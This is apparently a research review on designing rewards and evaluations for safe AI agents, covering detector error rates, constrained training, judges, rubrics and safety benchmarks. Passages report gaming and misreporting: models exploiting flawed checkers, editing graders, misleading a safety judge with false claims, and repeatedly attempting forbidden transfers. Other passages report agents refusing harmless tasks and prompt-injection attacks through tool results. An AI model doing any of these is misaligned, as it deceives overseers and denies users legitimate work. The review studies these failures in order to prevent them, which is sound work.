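This kind of judge could catch the login details leaked by email. But it works mainly from text, so it couldn't easily replace the detectors for an agent that sees only screenshots.

The version with 4 billion parameters classified 92.2% of runs correctly on R-Judge, an older test, and 72.4% on a harder one. The harder test, from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000 synthetic runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe after a human audit. They average about eight times the length of R-Judge's runs, and in some of them a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later.

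A judge's accuracy counts missed unsafe runs and false alarms together, but the two errors affect training differently. The detection rate is the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that it flags. Both rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of safe and unsafe runs.

| Judge, tested on *ATBench* | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
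|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG 1.5*, 4B | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| *AgentDoG 1.5*, 4B, also trained to diagnose causes and harms | 76% | 19% | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without judge training | 21% | 29% | −8 |

On R-Judge, the standard 4B version detected 94% of unsafe runs and had a false-alarm rate of about 9%. On *ATBench*, Qwen3.5-4B, the model it was trained from, flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones, so its verdicts were slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy of about 46% might, on its own, suggest that it was only guessing.

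Rule-based checkers and model judges can each err in either direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on which kind it is. In mathematics training, rule-based checkers often reject correct answers and model judges often accept wrong ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Software tests are also programs, but they tend to accept faulty code because they cover only some of the ways it can fail. Hazard detectors have the same weakness. The standard *AgentDoG 1.5* judge, by contrast, made more false alarms than misses on *ATBench*.

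### Attempted and completed violations

When something stops an agent, it matters whether the detector records attempts or only their effects. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured both in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger payments to get around the limit. One version of the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers and recorded the attempts, while the other let them through.

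On tasks that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of cases in the permissive version. Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that measuring only outcomes understates the risk, because a guardrail can hide an agent's persistent attempts to break the rules.

The size of the gap is doubtful. The two rates come from different versions of the bank, and it isn't clear why so many violations would fail in the version that allows them. One rate is exactly half the other, and the sample size is given as 50 per condition in one place and 100 in another, so the difference may partly reflect how the runs were pooled. Llama 3.1 is also an old model. The argument against measuring only effects doesn't depend on these numbers, though. In the blocking version, a reward based only on effects would never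 record a violation, so an agent that tried to break the rules in 82% of its runs would appear safe. Training would give it no reason to stop trying, and the behavior would become dangerous if the agent were later used without the block.

Kang and colleagues avoid this problem because most of their detectors respond to what the agent does, whether or not harm follows. Clicking a painted pop-up doesn't affect the computer, and calling the simulated tools destroys nothing, but both actions count as triggers. An agent can therefore make dangerous mistakes in training without causing damage.

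A detector that checks each action separately can miss a violation spread over several actions. In one example from the bank, the agent had to transfer $2,000 and made two transfers of $1,000. Each was within the limit, but together they broke the rule against splitting payments. To catch this, the detector must keep a record of earlier transfers or read the whole run.

### How errors change the break-even risk

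Let D be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. As before, a is the value of safe success, b of unsafe success and c of safe failure. A false alarm gives a safe success the reward for an unsafe one, and a missed trigger does the reverse. The expected rewards for runs that complete the task are therefore:

- safe success: a − F·(a − b)
- unsafe success: a − D·(a − b)

Subtracting the second from the first gives (D − F)·(a − b). Detection errors therefore multiply the expected reward gap between safe and unsafe success by D − F, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the judge performed in training as it did on *ATBench*, the gap of 0.5 in the *AgentDoG 1.5* reward would shrink to about 0.22.

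Errors also change the comparison with stopping. Suppose the agent always finishes if it tries, and the detector makes false alarms only on completed runs. If the agent triggers the risk with probability q, the detector flags the run with probability F + (D − F)·q. Going ahead is worthwhile as long as this is below the intended break-even risk, q₀ = (a − c)/(a − b). The actual break-even risk is therefore

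(q₀ − F) / (D − F)

With rewards of 1 for safe success, −9 for unsafe success and 0 for stopping, the intended break-even risk is 10%. The table shows how detection errors change it.

| False-alarm rate | 100% detection | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose completing a task earns a reward of 1 and a detected trigger brings a penalty of 10. With 5% false alarms and 90% detection, a safe success is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average and an unsafe success 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so the agent should go ahead only if its risk is below 0.5/8.5, or about 5.9%. With 10% false alarms, a safe success is worth 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, the same as stopping. Catching more real triggers doesn't change this, because the penalties on safe successes come from false alarms.

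Missed triggers have the opposite effect. If the detector catches half of all triggers and raises no false alarms, the agent can accept twice the intended risk. A reward that penalised only completed violations would have the same effect if half of all attempts failed.

Severe penalties therefore need a very reliable detector. The false-alarm rate must be lower than the risk the designer accepts, so a tolerance of 1% requires fewer than one false alarm in 100 safe runs. With *AgentDoG 1.5*'s error rates from *ATBench*, a safe success under the 1, −9 and 0 levels would receive an average reward of about −2.5, and the agent would do best to refuse everything. Even with the rates from R-Judge, the break-even risk would fall below 1%. These errors matter much less under the milder levels in *AgentDoG 1.5*, where a safe success would still receive about 0.82 on average, far more than a safe failure.

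The assumption that false alarms affect only completed runs is often roughly right, because when a single trigger makes the whole run unsafe, the chance of a false alarm grows with every step. A detector that wrongly fired on 1% of steps, independently, would flag 26% of safe 30-step runs but only 2% of runs in which the agent stopped after two steps. If false alarms were equally common when the agent stopped and also subtracted 9 points then, the break-even risk in the 5% and 90% example would return to about 11%, because stopping would no longer protect the agent from them.

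A designer who knows both error rates can adjust the rewards to restore the intended averages. For example, if the detector flags 5% of safe runs and 90% of unsafe ones, giving completed runs about +1.59 without an alarm and −10.18 with one makes a safe success worth 1 on average and an unsafe success worth −9. This works only if the errors are random and the algorithm preserves the size of the differences between rewards, which standard GRPO doesn't. The error rates also have to be estimated. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* does this for mathematics by having a small language model review answers that the main checker rejected. A second judge could similarly review flagged runs to estimate how often the alarms are false.

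### What random errors do during training

Training can withstand many random errors when it only has to separate good results from bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes and found that D − F, or Youden's index, determines the direction of learning. If the index is positive, good results become more common. If it is 0, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, bad results take over. The paper's experiments with a small model that wrote Python code showed the same change of direction at 0. Training with a judge like the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, which has an index of −8 points on *ATBench*, would therefore tend to make an agent behave unsafely.

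*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also trained models to write code, adding random errors to the results of software tests. The best test score during training was 0.892 when the tests rejected 5% of good programs and accepted 5% of bad ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. These scores are mostly peaks from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

Some models are less robust. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model kept most of its gains when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. It is also unclear whether accepting bad results does more damage than rejecting good ones. Rad and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does when the index is the same, but *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns that its own comparisons don't settle the question.

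These results don't carry over directly to agents that can stop. When a program is either good or bad, a positive index means good programs earn more reward on average, so errors mainly slow learning. Stopping gives an agent a third option. If false alarms reduce the average reward for safe success below the reward for stopping, more training moves the agent towards refusal, even though the index is still positive.

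False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as the agent improves. Suppose the detector catches 90% of triggered risks and wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. If the agent triggers the risk in 5% of its completed runs, slightly more than half of the alarms are false. If it triggers the risk in only 1%, about 85% are false. False alarms also produce updates from groups in which every run should have received the same reward, and which would otherwise produce none. In a group of eight safe successes, there is a 34% chance that at least one is flagged, and standard GRPO then pushes the model away from that run. These pushes cancel out over time if the errors are truly random, but if the detector tends to flag a particular harmless action, the agent learns to avoid that action.

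### How training can exploit a detector

An agent can't exploit a random error, because nothing it does makes the error more likely. But many errors follow a pattern. If the agent sometimes does something harmful that the detector misses, and gets a higher reward as a result, training will make that behaviour more common, even if the agent doesn't know that a detector exists.

In a controlled experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained on arithmetic problems with an accurate checker answered 85.6% correctly. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model got only 0.6% right. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this drop. The harm depended on how often the model triggered the flaw by chance at the start of training and how much reward it gained by doing so. A low error rate before training therefore doesn't show that a checker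 is safe to train with if the agent can learn to cause the error on purpose.

Models have also exploited language-model judges. In one case, a trained model eventually answered with the phrase "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge accepted it as correct. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved.

Unlike the judges in these cases, which scored correctness, a safety judge is right to approve a run in which the agent does nothing, so the reward levels must discourage inaction. A safety judge can fail by approving a harmful run that looks harmless. For instance, an agent might write that it has confirmed the address of an imitation page and then enter a password there. If that claim led the judge to approve the run, training would reinforce both the false reassurance and the leak. Showing the judge only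 the agent's actions and the environment's responses would prevent this, but it would also remove some evidence about why the agent acted.

Agents can exploit programs too. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited the graders at rates between 0% and 22.3% in tests of tool-using agents graded by scripts. The worst results came when the model could alter the grader. In one experiment, a small model learned to do so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A risk detector should therefore run where the agent can't edit the detector's code or records.

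### Safeguards in AgentDoG 1.5

*AgentDoG 1.5* takes two precautions against what it calls safety reward hacking. The first is to exclude every run with a corrupted or cut-off tool call from the calculation that updates the model. If an agent produces a garbled command that the software can't carry out, nothing harmful happens, and the judge may call the run safe. On a misuse task, where the reward is the safety score alone, that run would receive the full reward.

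This prevents training from reinforcing the broken commands but doesn't penalise them. The excluded runs could still influence training if their rewards count towards the group's average, because an undeserved reward of 1 would lower the advantage of every other run in the group.

The second precaution is to train on three versions of a task in the same or neighbouring updates: a clean one, one with malicious text planted in the environment, and one with a malicious request from the user. For example, the agent might have to pay an invoice in the first, pay it while ignoring an instruction hidden in a note in the second, and refuse to divert the payment to someone else in the third. Because the versions look alike and are trained on close together, the agent has to attend to what distinguishes them. This makes crude strategies such as blanket refusal less rewarding, though it doesn't make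 the judge more accurate.

The published results compare stages of training, not training with and without these precautions, so they don't show how much either precaution helps. Neither precaution would stop an agent that used valid commands and misled the judge with a plausible explanation. *AgentDoG 1.5* also used the same judge to select imitation examples and to score reinforcement learning runs, so a blind spot could affect both stages. Tests after training that required a judge used a different model, GLM-5.1, so the same blind spot is less likely to hide the problem in the results.

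Error rates measured before training may later change. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. If a safety judge's detection rate also fell from 68% to 17% while its false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the break-even risk under the reward levels of 1, −9 and 0 would rise from 8% to 42%, so the agent could take much greater risks without any change to the reward formula.

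Developers can catch this by having people check a sample of recent runs throughout training, including runs the judge marked as safe. Adding more model judges helps less because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study in the survey, nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

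## When is it better to keep completion and risk as separate signals?

A designer who uses a graded reward fixes the trade-off between completion and risk before training starts. Other methods keep the two more separate. Some developers limit how often the agent may trigger a risk and adjust the penalty automatically during training to meet that limit. Others ask a judge which of two runs is better, or grade each run on many small criteria.

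### Limiting the trigger rate

In constrained training, the designer chooses a maximum trigger rate, d, instead of a penalty. The agent should complete as many tasks as it can while staying within the limit:

maximise P(task completed), subject to P(risk triggered) ≤ d

The usual way to train an agent on this problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with a weight λ:

maximise P(task completed) − λ·(P(risk triggered) − d)

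The λ·d term is the same for every run, so it doesn't affect which runs score higher. The rest is an ordinary reward, in which a run earns 1 for completing the task and loses λ for triggering the risk. At any moment in training, the reward therefore has four possible values, depending on whether the run completes the task and whether it triggers the risk.

| λ | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Break-even risk |
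|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | 1 | 1 − λ | 0 | −λ | 1/λ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 200% (never stop) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | −9 | 0 | −10 | 10% |

These break-even risks are for an agent that always finishes. As before, an agent that finishes less often should accept less risk.

Unlike the values in a fixed table, λ changes during training. After each round, the software compares the measured trigger rate with the limit and adjusts the weight, without letting it fall below 0:

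new λ = λ + α·(trigger rate − d)

α sets how much λ, the weight on the risk penalty, changes. If the agent triggers the risk more often than the limit allows, λ rises and avoiding the risk matters more. Once the rate drops below the limit, λ falls and completion counts for more again. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how dangerous the tasks are or how skilled the agent will become.

However, the software can only measure the triggers that the detector reports, including false alarms. If the limit on triggers is lower than the false-alarm rate, even a perfectly safe agent exceeds it, and the penalty weight λ keeps rising until the agent starts giving up on tasks.

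Rare hazards cause a different problem, because the penalty weight λ rises slowly. If the limit is 1%, the agent triggers the risk in 2% of runs, and α is 0.05, λ rises by an average of 0.0005 per update and would need 20,000 updates to get from 0 to 10. To get there in the 100 rounds or fewer that Kang and colleagues used, the designer would have to choose a much larger α or start λ close to its final value, which still requires estimating the right penalty.

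A limit on average risk also permits large risks on individual tasks. Suppose half the tasks carry a 2% risk, half carry a 30% risk, and the limit is 5%. An agent that always finishes can attempt all the safer tasks and about 27% of the dangerous ones without exceeding the limit, even though the user faces a 30% risk on each dangerous task it attempts.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) makes a similar objection to limits on the expected total cost of a run. Such limits average danger over the whole run, but a self-driving car must keep a safe distance at every moment. Counting a run as unsafe if it triggers a risk even once avoids averaging within runs, but not across them.

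### A robot trained under a limit

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes constrained training for robot arms that follow written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with obstacles in the way. Touching an obstacle is the risk trigger. The robot's control model trains inside a second model that predicts the result of each movement as video, so its mistakes don't damage anything. One classifier estimates from the predicted frames whether the robot has completed the task, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step.

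The control model produces 16 runs from each starting scene. The training software normalises the completion scores and the contact costs separately, then subtracts λ times the normalised cost from the normalised completion score. Because the software applies λ after normalisation, raising it always gives the cost more weight, whereas standard GRPO would cancel much of the increase. However, λ no longer corresponds exactly to the table above, because its effect depends on how widely the two scores vary in each group of 16 runs.

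The researchers tested the robot on 16 simulated tasks with obstacles arranged as in training and recorded completion and collisions separately. The table combines their figures into the four outcomes. WMPO is an earlier method that also uses a predictive video model but sets no limit on collisions, while SafeVLA sets a limit but has no video model. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

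| Training method | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free examples only | 39% | 13% | 25% | 23% |
| WMPO | 45% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| SafeVLA | 45% | 9% | 26% | 20% |
| *SafeDojo* | 53% | 11% | 20% | 16% |

*SafeDojo* had a safe success rate of 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, mostly because it completed more tasks. Its robot touched an obstacle in 27% of runs, and SafeVLA's did in 29%. With obstacles in positions the robot hadn't seen in training, the two methods' safe success rates were practically equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots, *SafeDojo* succeeded safely in 35 of 50 runs and SafeVLA in 18.

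These methods differ in more than how they penalise risk. To examine λ more closely, the researchers trained two versions on one task, both starting with λ at 0.3. With an adaptive λ, the robot completed the task in 60% of all runs and did so safely in 48%. With a fixed λ, it completed the task in 68% of all runs and did so safely in 46%. Adapting λ cut unsafe successes from 22% to 12% of runs but hardly changed safe successes. The percentages are all even, which suggests 50 runs per version, so the two-point gain in safe successes may be a single run.

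The starting value of λ made a much bigger difference. On the same task, the rate of safe success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The researchers explain that training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the early values of λ shaped what the robot learned. With their settings, λ can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so it needs at least 40 updates to get from 0.6 to 0.2. Constrained training therefore still required them to choose a starting penalty, although they no longer had to choose a fixed one.

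The choice of what to limit also matters. *SafeDojo* limits the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps of a run to 0.2. A run with certain contact at three steps and no risk at any other would average 3/16, or about 0.19, and stay within the limit. For the version chosen for testing, the predicted value averaged 0.101, about half the limit, yet the robot collided in more than a quarter of the simulated test runs. The researchers acknowledge that meeting their limit on predicted values doesn't establish that the robot meets a limit in actual use. A designer who wants risks triggered in at most 5% of runs should limit that share directly and measure it in the environment where the agent will work.

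### Comparing whole runs

People often find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score each one. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train agents that call tools. In its framework, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan at the start of each turn. It can then write a separate safety check, for example on whether the next action could expose private data or be impossible to undo. Finally, it calls a tool, answers the user, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run and records a reason.

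The agent decides when to write a check. In tests after training, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote one on 72% of turns and Qwen3-4B on only 0.1%. The refusal tool would also be useful with an ordinary graded reward, because it lets software distinguish a deliberate stop from a failed run.

During training, the agent attempts each task four times. GPT-4o compares the runs in pairs, including the agent's written reasoning, and picks the safer and more appropriate one or marks a tie. A run earns 1 point per win and 0.5 per tie, for a score between 0 and 3. Additional terms reward correct formatting and penalise long turns, and GRPO uses the total.

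Agarwal and colleagues argue that a single score for each run doesn't show when an agent went wrong. One agent may refuse a planted instruction immediately, while another follows it to a login page before giving up. Both leave the task unfinished. A judge might give them the same score if it rates each run separately, but it can rank the early refusal higher if it compares the runs side by side.

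To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of judge. They used AgentHarm, which pairs malicious tasks with similar harmless ones, and Agent Security Bench, which tests agents on attacks hidden in prompts and tool results.

| Measure | Judge scores runs separately | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tasks refused | 79% | 87% |
| Successful attacks through the user's prompt | 51% | 42% |
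| Successful attacks through tool results | 44% | 33% |
| Harmless tasks refused (AgentHarm) | 10% | 15% |
| Harmless tasks completed (Agent Security Bench) | 89% | 84% |

Pairwise comparison made the agent safer but also more likely to refuse harmless work. It isn't clear that it would have the same advantage over a graded reward, because the experiment compared it with a binary one, where a judge scored each run separately as "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A four-level reward with a check at every step already separates an early refusal, which is a safe failure, from a late one, which is an unsafe failure if following the instruction counts as triggering the risk. It would miss finer differences, such as how far each of two agents went after triggering the risk.

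The written safety check had mixed effects. Without it, the agent refused 59% of malicious tasks instead of 87%, but attacks through tool results succeeded in 24% of cases instead of 33%. Results also varied between models. Phi-4 was overcautious before training, and MOSAIC reduced its refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, but the success rate of attacks through the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

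#### What a win count leaves out

Counting wins ignores how much better one run is than another. Suppose three runs complete the task safely and equally well, and the fourth is worse. The fourth gets 0 and the others get 2 each, whether the agent in the fourth run leaked a password or just took a clumsy route.

This also removes the designer's control over the break-even risk. Suppose the judge ranks safe success first, stopping second and unsafe success third, and that an agent which attempts the task always finishes it. If its chance of triggering the risk is q, an attempt beats a stop with probability 1 − q and loses with probability q. Attempting therefore earns more on average whenever q is below 50%, however serious the harm. For example, the agent would earn more on average by attempting a task with a 40% chance of leaking a password than by stopping. Because the judge reads the whole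 run, it could correct this by marking down reckless actions that happened to end well. But it would have to estimate the risk and weigh its severity without a stated tolerance.

The ranking is also harder to inspect when it exists only in a judge's decisions. Agarwal and colleagues instruct the judge to prefer helpful completion to refusal in borderline cases. In one of their examples, a user asks for recent research on sound therapy. The agent that found and summarised a relevant file scored 2.5, the one that refused scored 2, and two that gave general answers scored 1 and 0.5. Despite its instructions, the judge had twice preferred a refusal on a harmless question.

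Pairwise judging takes much more computation as groups grow. Four runs need 6 comparisons, eight need 28 and sixteen need 120, and the judge must read two complete runs for each comparison. In one training run that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the judge also chose the run shown first in about 60% of comparisons. They randomise the order, so this bias doesn't favour any particular run on average, but it makes individual scores noisier.

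### Grading a run on several criteria

A rubric divides the judgment into small questions with definite answers. In *RUBAS*, GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each training task. The criteria fall into four groups: tool use, arguments (the details the agent passes to a tool), the reply to the user, and helpfulness. For a payment, the criteria might require the agent to look up the recipient first, keep the amount below 1,000, and leave passwords out of its reply.

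Programs check all the criteria except whether the agent refused, which a language model decides. The programs inspect the tool calls or search the text for forbidden patterns, which is cheaper and more predictable than asking a model to judge the whole run. On a sample of 200 tasks, criteria that people had revised were generally stricter than those written by models.

Each group of criteria gets a score from −1 (the run meets none of them) to 1 (it meets all of them). The reward is a weighted average of the four scores. The weights depend on whether the task is harmful, harmless or sensitive, meaning legitimate but easy to get dangerously wrong. The table lists the weights and the resulting rewards for two cases in which the agent fails every criterion in one group and meets all the others.

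| Task type | Weights: tools, arguments, reply, helpfulness | Reward if only tool use fails | Reward if only helpfulness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3, 0.5, 2.5, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitive | 2.5, 2, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Harmless | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3 | 0.78 | −0.33 |

Because GRPO receives only this average, *RUBAS* is effectively a graded reward with many levels. On sensitive tasks, an agent that breaks every rule on tool use but helps the user gets the same reward as one that obeys every rule but doesn't help. The researchers chose the weights by experiment, and a reader would notice this tie only by calculating the rewards.

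Unfinished runs need their own rule. *RUBAS* gives −0.5 to a run that exceeds the length limit and −1 to a finished run that fails every criterion. An agent that was about to fail every criterion would therefore lose less by writing until it exceeded the limit. *RUBAS* also applies a penalty of 0.6 to discourage agents from leaving out their reasoning, which some might otherwise do as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

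The researchers compared the rubric with a reward from a guard model, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content. The guard model scored each finished run 1 if it was safe and −1 if it wasn't. Average risk combines four safety tests, most of which measure how often attacks succeed, and lower is better.

| Model | Average risk before training | With guard-model reward | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
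| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 27.7 | 24.8 |

Both rewards produced almost the same accuracy on ordinary tool calls, about 79% for the smaller model and 82% for the larger one. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the guard-model reward led to repetitive text or missing tool calls in all three training attempts. The rubric lowered that model's average risk from 37.1 to 28.2 and slightly improved its tool calls.

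The guard-model reward is a weak baseline because it has only two levels for finished runs and no term for helping the user. A simple set of rules, which rewarded refusing harmful tasks, using tools on harmless ones, and using only safe tools on sensitive ones, did slightly better on both Qwen models. Its average risk was 24.2 on the smaller model and 26.4 on the larger one, so the rubric's lead over it on the larger model is only 1.6 points. *RUBAS* includes no comparison with a four-level reward.

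Adding criteria didn't always make the agent safer. When the researchers removed one group of criteria at a time, dropping those for replies worsened average risk by 12.0 points, and dropping those for tool use worsened it by 5.7. But dropping the criteria for arguments improved average risk by 6.2 points, though it also lowered accuracy on tool calls by 3.8 points. Letting GPT-5.1 choose the weights for each task had no clear benefit over using fixed weights.

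#### Rewarding intermediate steps

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching for documents, and rewards their individual actions as well as the final answer. In the paper's experiments, training only for correct answers made these agents more dangerous. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers from a 3-billion-parameter agent rose from 39.8% to 51.4%.

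Their solution mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests. For harmful requests, a safe answer earns 1 to 4 points for helpfulness and an unsafe one receives a penalty. Each search query also receives a reward if a judge considers it safe and a penalty otherwise. The training algorithm receives this signal at the end of the query, so it can attribute the signal to the query itself. Later queries count for less and the number of rewarded queries is capped, which limits how much an agent can gain by adding harmless searches.

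The method reduced harmful answers by more than 70% across three sets of requests, and its agents answered ordinary questions about as accurately as agents trained for accuracy alone. It also requires a judge to evaluate every query. A harmless query can still return dangerous material, so the reward for the final answer is still needed.

### When is a fixed table enough?

A fixed table needs only four reward values and two yes-or-no results per run. It works with any algorithm that accepts a terminal reward, and with programmed detectors it takes almost no computation to apply. Pairwise judging would have required Kang and colleagues to make 112 comparisons in every round for their four tasks with eight attempts each. A table is also easy to check, because an outsider can replay a sample of runs, decide which of the four outcomes occurred, and confirm that each run received the right reward.

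The table also makes the designer's ranking explicit. Readers of *AgentDoG 1.5* can see from its values how unsafe success ranks against safe failure, and can object. In constrained training, unsafe success ranks above safe failure until λ passes 1, and then the order reverses, possibly in the middle of training. For a single, well-defined hazard that the agent can avoid in every task, the simplicity of a table seems to matter more than the flexibility of the alternatives.

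A table becomes unwieldy when there are several kinds of risk. Kang and colleagues use five types of hazard. If all five could occur in the same task, there would be 64 combinations of completion and triggers, too many to value one by one. Constrained training needs only a limit for each hazard, with its own weight:

reward = completion − λ₁·(password leak) − λ₂·(pop-up click) − …

A designer might allow leaks in 0.1% of runs and pop-up clicks in 5%. A single 5% limit on all triggers would be much weaker, because it would permit leaks in up to 5% of runs.

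Constrained training is also preferable when the trigger rate must stay below a set maximum. The table sets how much risk the agent should accept in one attempt, but the overall rate also depends on the tasks. With a break-even risk of 10%, an agent should attempt every task in a set where each carries an 8% risk, and its trigger rate would be 8%. On a set where each task carries a 1% risk, the rate would be 1%. A developer who had to keep the rate below 2% on the riskier set would need to train the agent, measure the rate, change the table and train again. Constrained training makes this adjustment as it goes, provided triggers are common enough to measure.

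A limit on average risk is too weak for events that should never happen, such as a payment to an unknown account. Lin and colleagues propose training an emergency controller to keep the system in safe states even if the regular controller makes the worst possible choices. The regular controller then learns to do the job efficiently within those states. They tested the method on a grid world and a simulated car, which are far simpler than a computer desktop. For a computer agent, it is more practical to block the payment in software and still penalise attempts during training.

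Other methods can also work better when people disagree about reward levels, depending on what they disagree about. Colleagues who can't agree whether a leak should score −9 or −99 may still agree that leaks must stay below one run in a thousand, or that one particular run was worse than another. But if they disagree about whether stopping is better than finishing unsafely, using a limit or a judge won't resolve the dispute. The limit they choose or the instructions they write for the judge will implicitly decide the question, which may be harder to notice than a number in a table.

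## How should such an agent be evaluated?

An agent's average reward in training is a poor test score because agents that behave very differently can earn the same average. The table shows three imaginary agents, scored with the *AgentDoG 1.5* values of 1 for safe success, 0.5 for unsafe success, 0.25 for safe failure and 0 for unsafe failure.

| Agent | What happens in its runs | Tasks completed | Risks triggered | Average reward |
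|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Always unsafe success | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Cautious | One third safe success, two thirds safe failure | 33% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Erratic | Half safe success, half unsafe failure | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

If the two middle values were swapped, the reckless agent would average 0.25, the cautious one 0.67 and the erratic one 0.5, so the ranking depends on the values as much as on the agents. The average can also rise while an agent becomes more dangerous. With the original values, an agent that fails safely in every run at the start of training and succeeds unsafely in every run at the end doubles its average from 0.25 to 0.5, while its trigger rate rises from 0 to 100%.

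### Counting the combinations

Reporting the completion rate and the trigger rate side by side is better, but it doesn't show how often the agent completed the task without triggering the risk. Suppose an agent completes the task in 60% of runs and avoids the risk in 60% of runs. It might succeed safely in 60% of runs and fail unsafely in the rest. Or it might succeed safely in only 20%, succeed unsafely in 40% and fail safely in 40%. If C is the share of runs completed and V is the share without a trigger, the rate of safe success is between C + V − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) and the smaller of C and V. To find the actual rate, an evaluator has to record both results for every run and count the runs that were both completed and safe.

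*RiOSWorld* checks completion and risk separately, so it could supply all four rates, but it reports results only for risk. A program checked whether the agent carried out the risky action, and GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it intended to. Averaged over ten models, all now old, and 13 kinds of risk, the agents intended the risky action in 85% of runs and carried it out in 60%. On forged login screens, the figures were 85% and 21%. Most of the agents that kept the account details safe there apparently meant to enter them but failed.

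Lyu and colleagues tested four robot-control models on 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot surfaces and fragile objects, and published all four rates for each model.

| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.35 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.22 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.16 |
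| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.12 |

ACT, the weakest model, triggered a risk in 49% of its runs, and OpenVLA-oft did so in 21%. More than half of ACT's failures were unsafe, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-oft's. The weak phone agent in *BeSafe-Bench* seldom got far enough to do harm, but a clumsy robot arm can hit something on any movement. So evaluators can't assume that weak agents look safer than they are, and have to count safe and unsafe failures separately.

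The adjusted score in the last column is a secondary summary that takes near misses into account. A failed or unsafe run counts as 0, and a safe success counts as

exp(−risk cost per step)

The risk cost rises when the robot enters a warning margin, such as the area close to a hot pan, even if it never crosses the safety limit. A safe success with a cost of 0.2 per step counts as 0.82. OpenVLA-oft's score is about 83% of its safe success rate and ACT's is 60%, so ACT took more risk even when it succeeded safely. The score therefore helps distinguish foresight from luck, but it can't replace the four rates, because a robot that stops and one that breaks a glass both score 0.

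### What a pass rate hides

*OSGuard* uses the conjunctive reward as its test score, so a task counts as passed only if the agent completes it safely. The agent passed 28 of the 45 tasks and completed the other 17 unsafely. *OSGuard* then added a guardrail, a second model that reviewed each proposed action and could block it. The agent still passed 28 tasks, which might suggest that the guardrail had no effect.

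The number of unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded safely without it. The pass rate stayed the same because the safe success gained offset the one lost, and stopping an unsafe run doesn't count as a pass. Three changed runs are too few to judge the guardrail, but larger effects could cancel out in the pass rate in the same way.

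The robot tests in *LEASH* use three outcomes: harm, safe success, and a safe but incomplete run. Harm takes precedence over completion, so finishing a task doesn't excuse causing harm. However, a robot that finishes its task by carrying milk over a power strip gets the same label as one that spills the milk and fails, even though unsafe success and unsafe failure often need different remedies. A robot that completes tasks dangerously needs better judgment, but *LEASH* attributes part of the harm by two of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, to unstable movement, which better judgment alone wouldn't fix.

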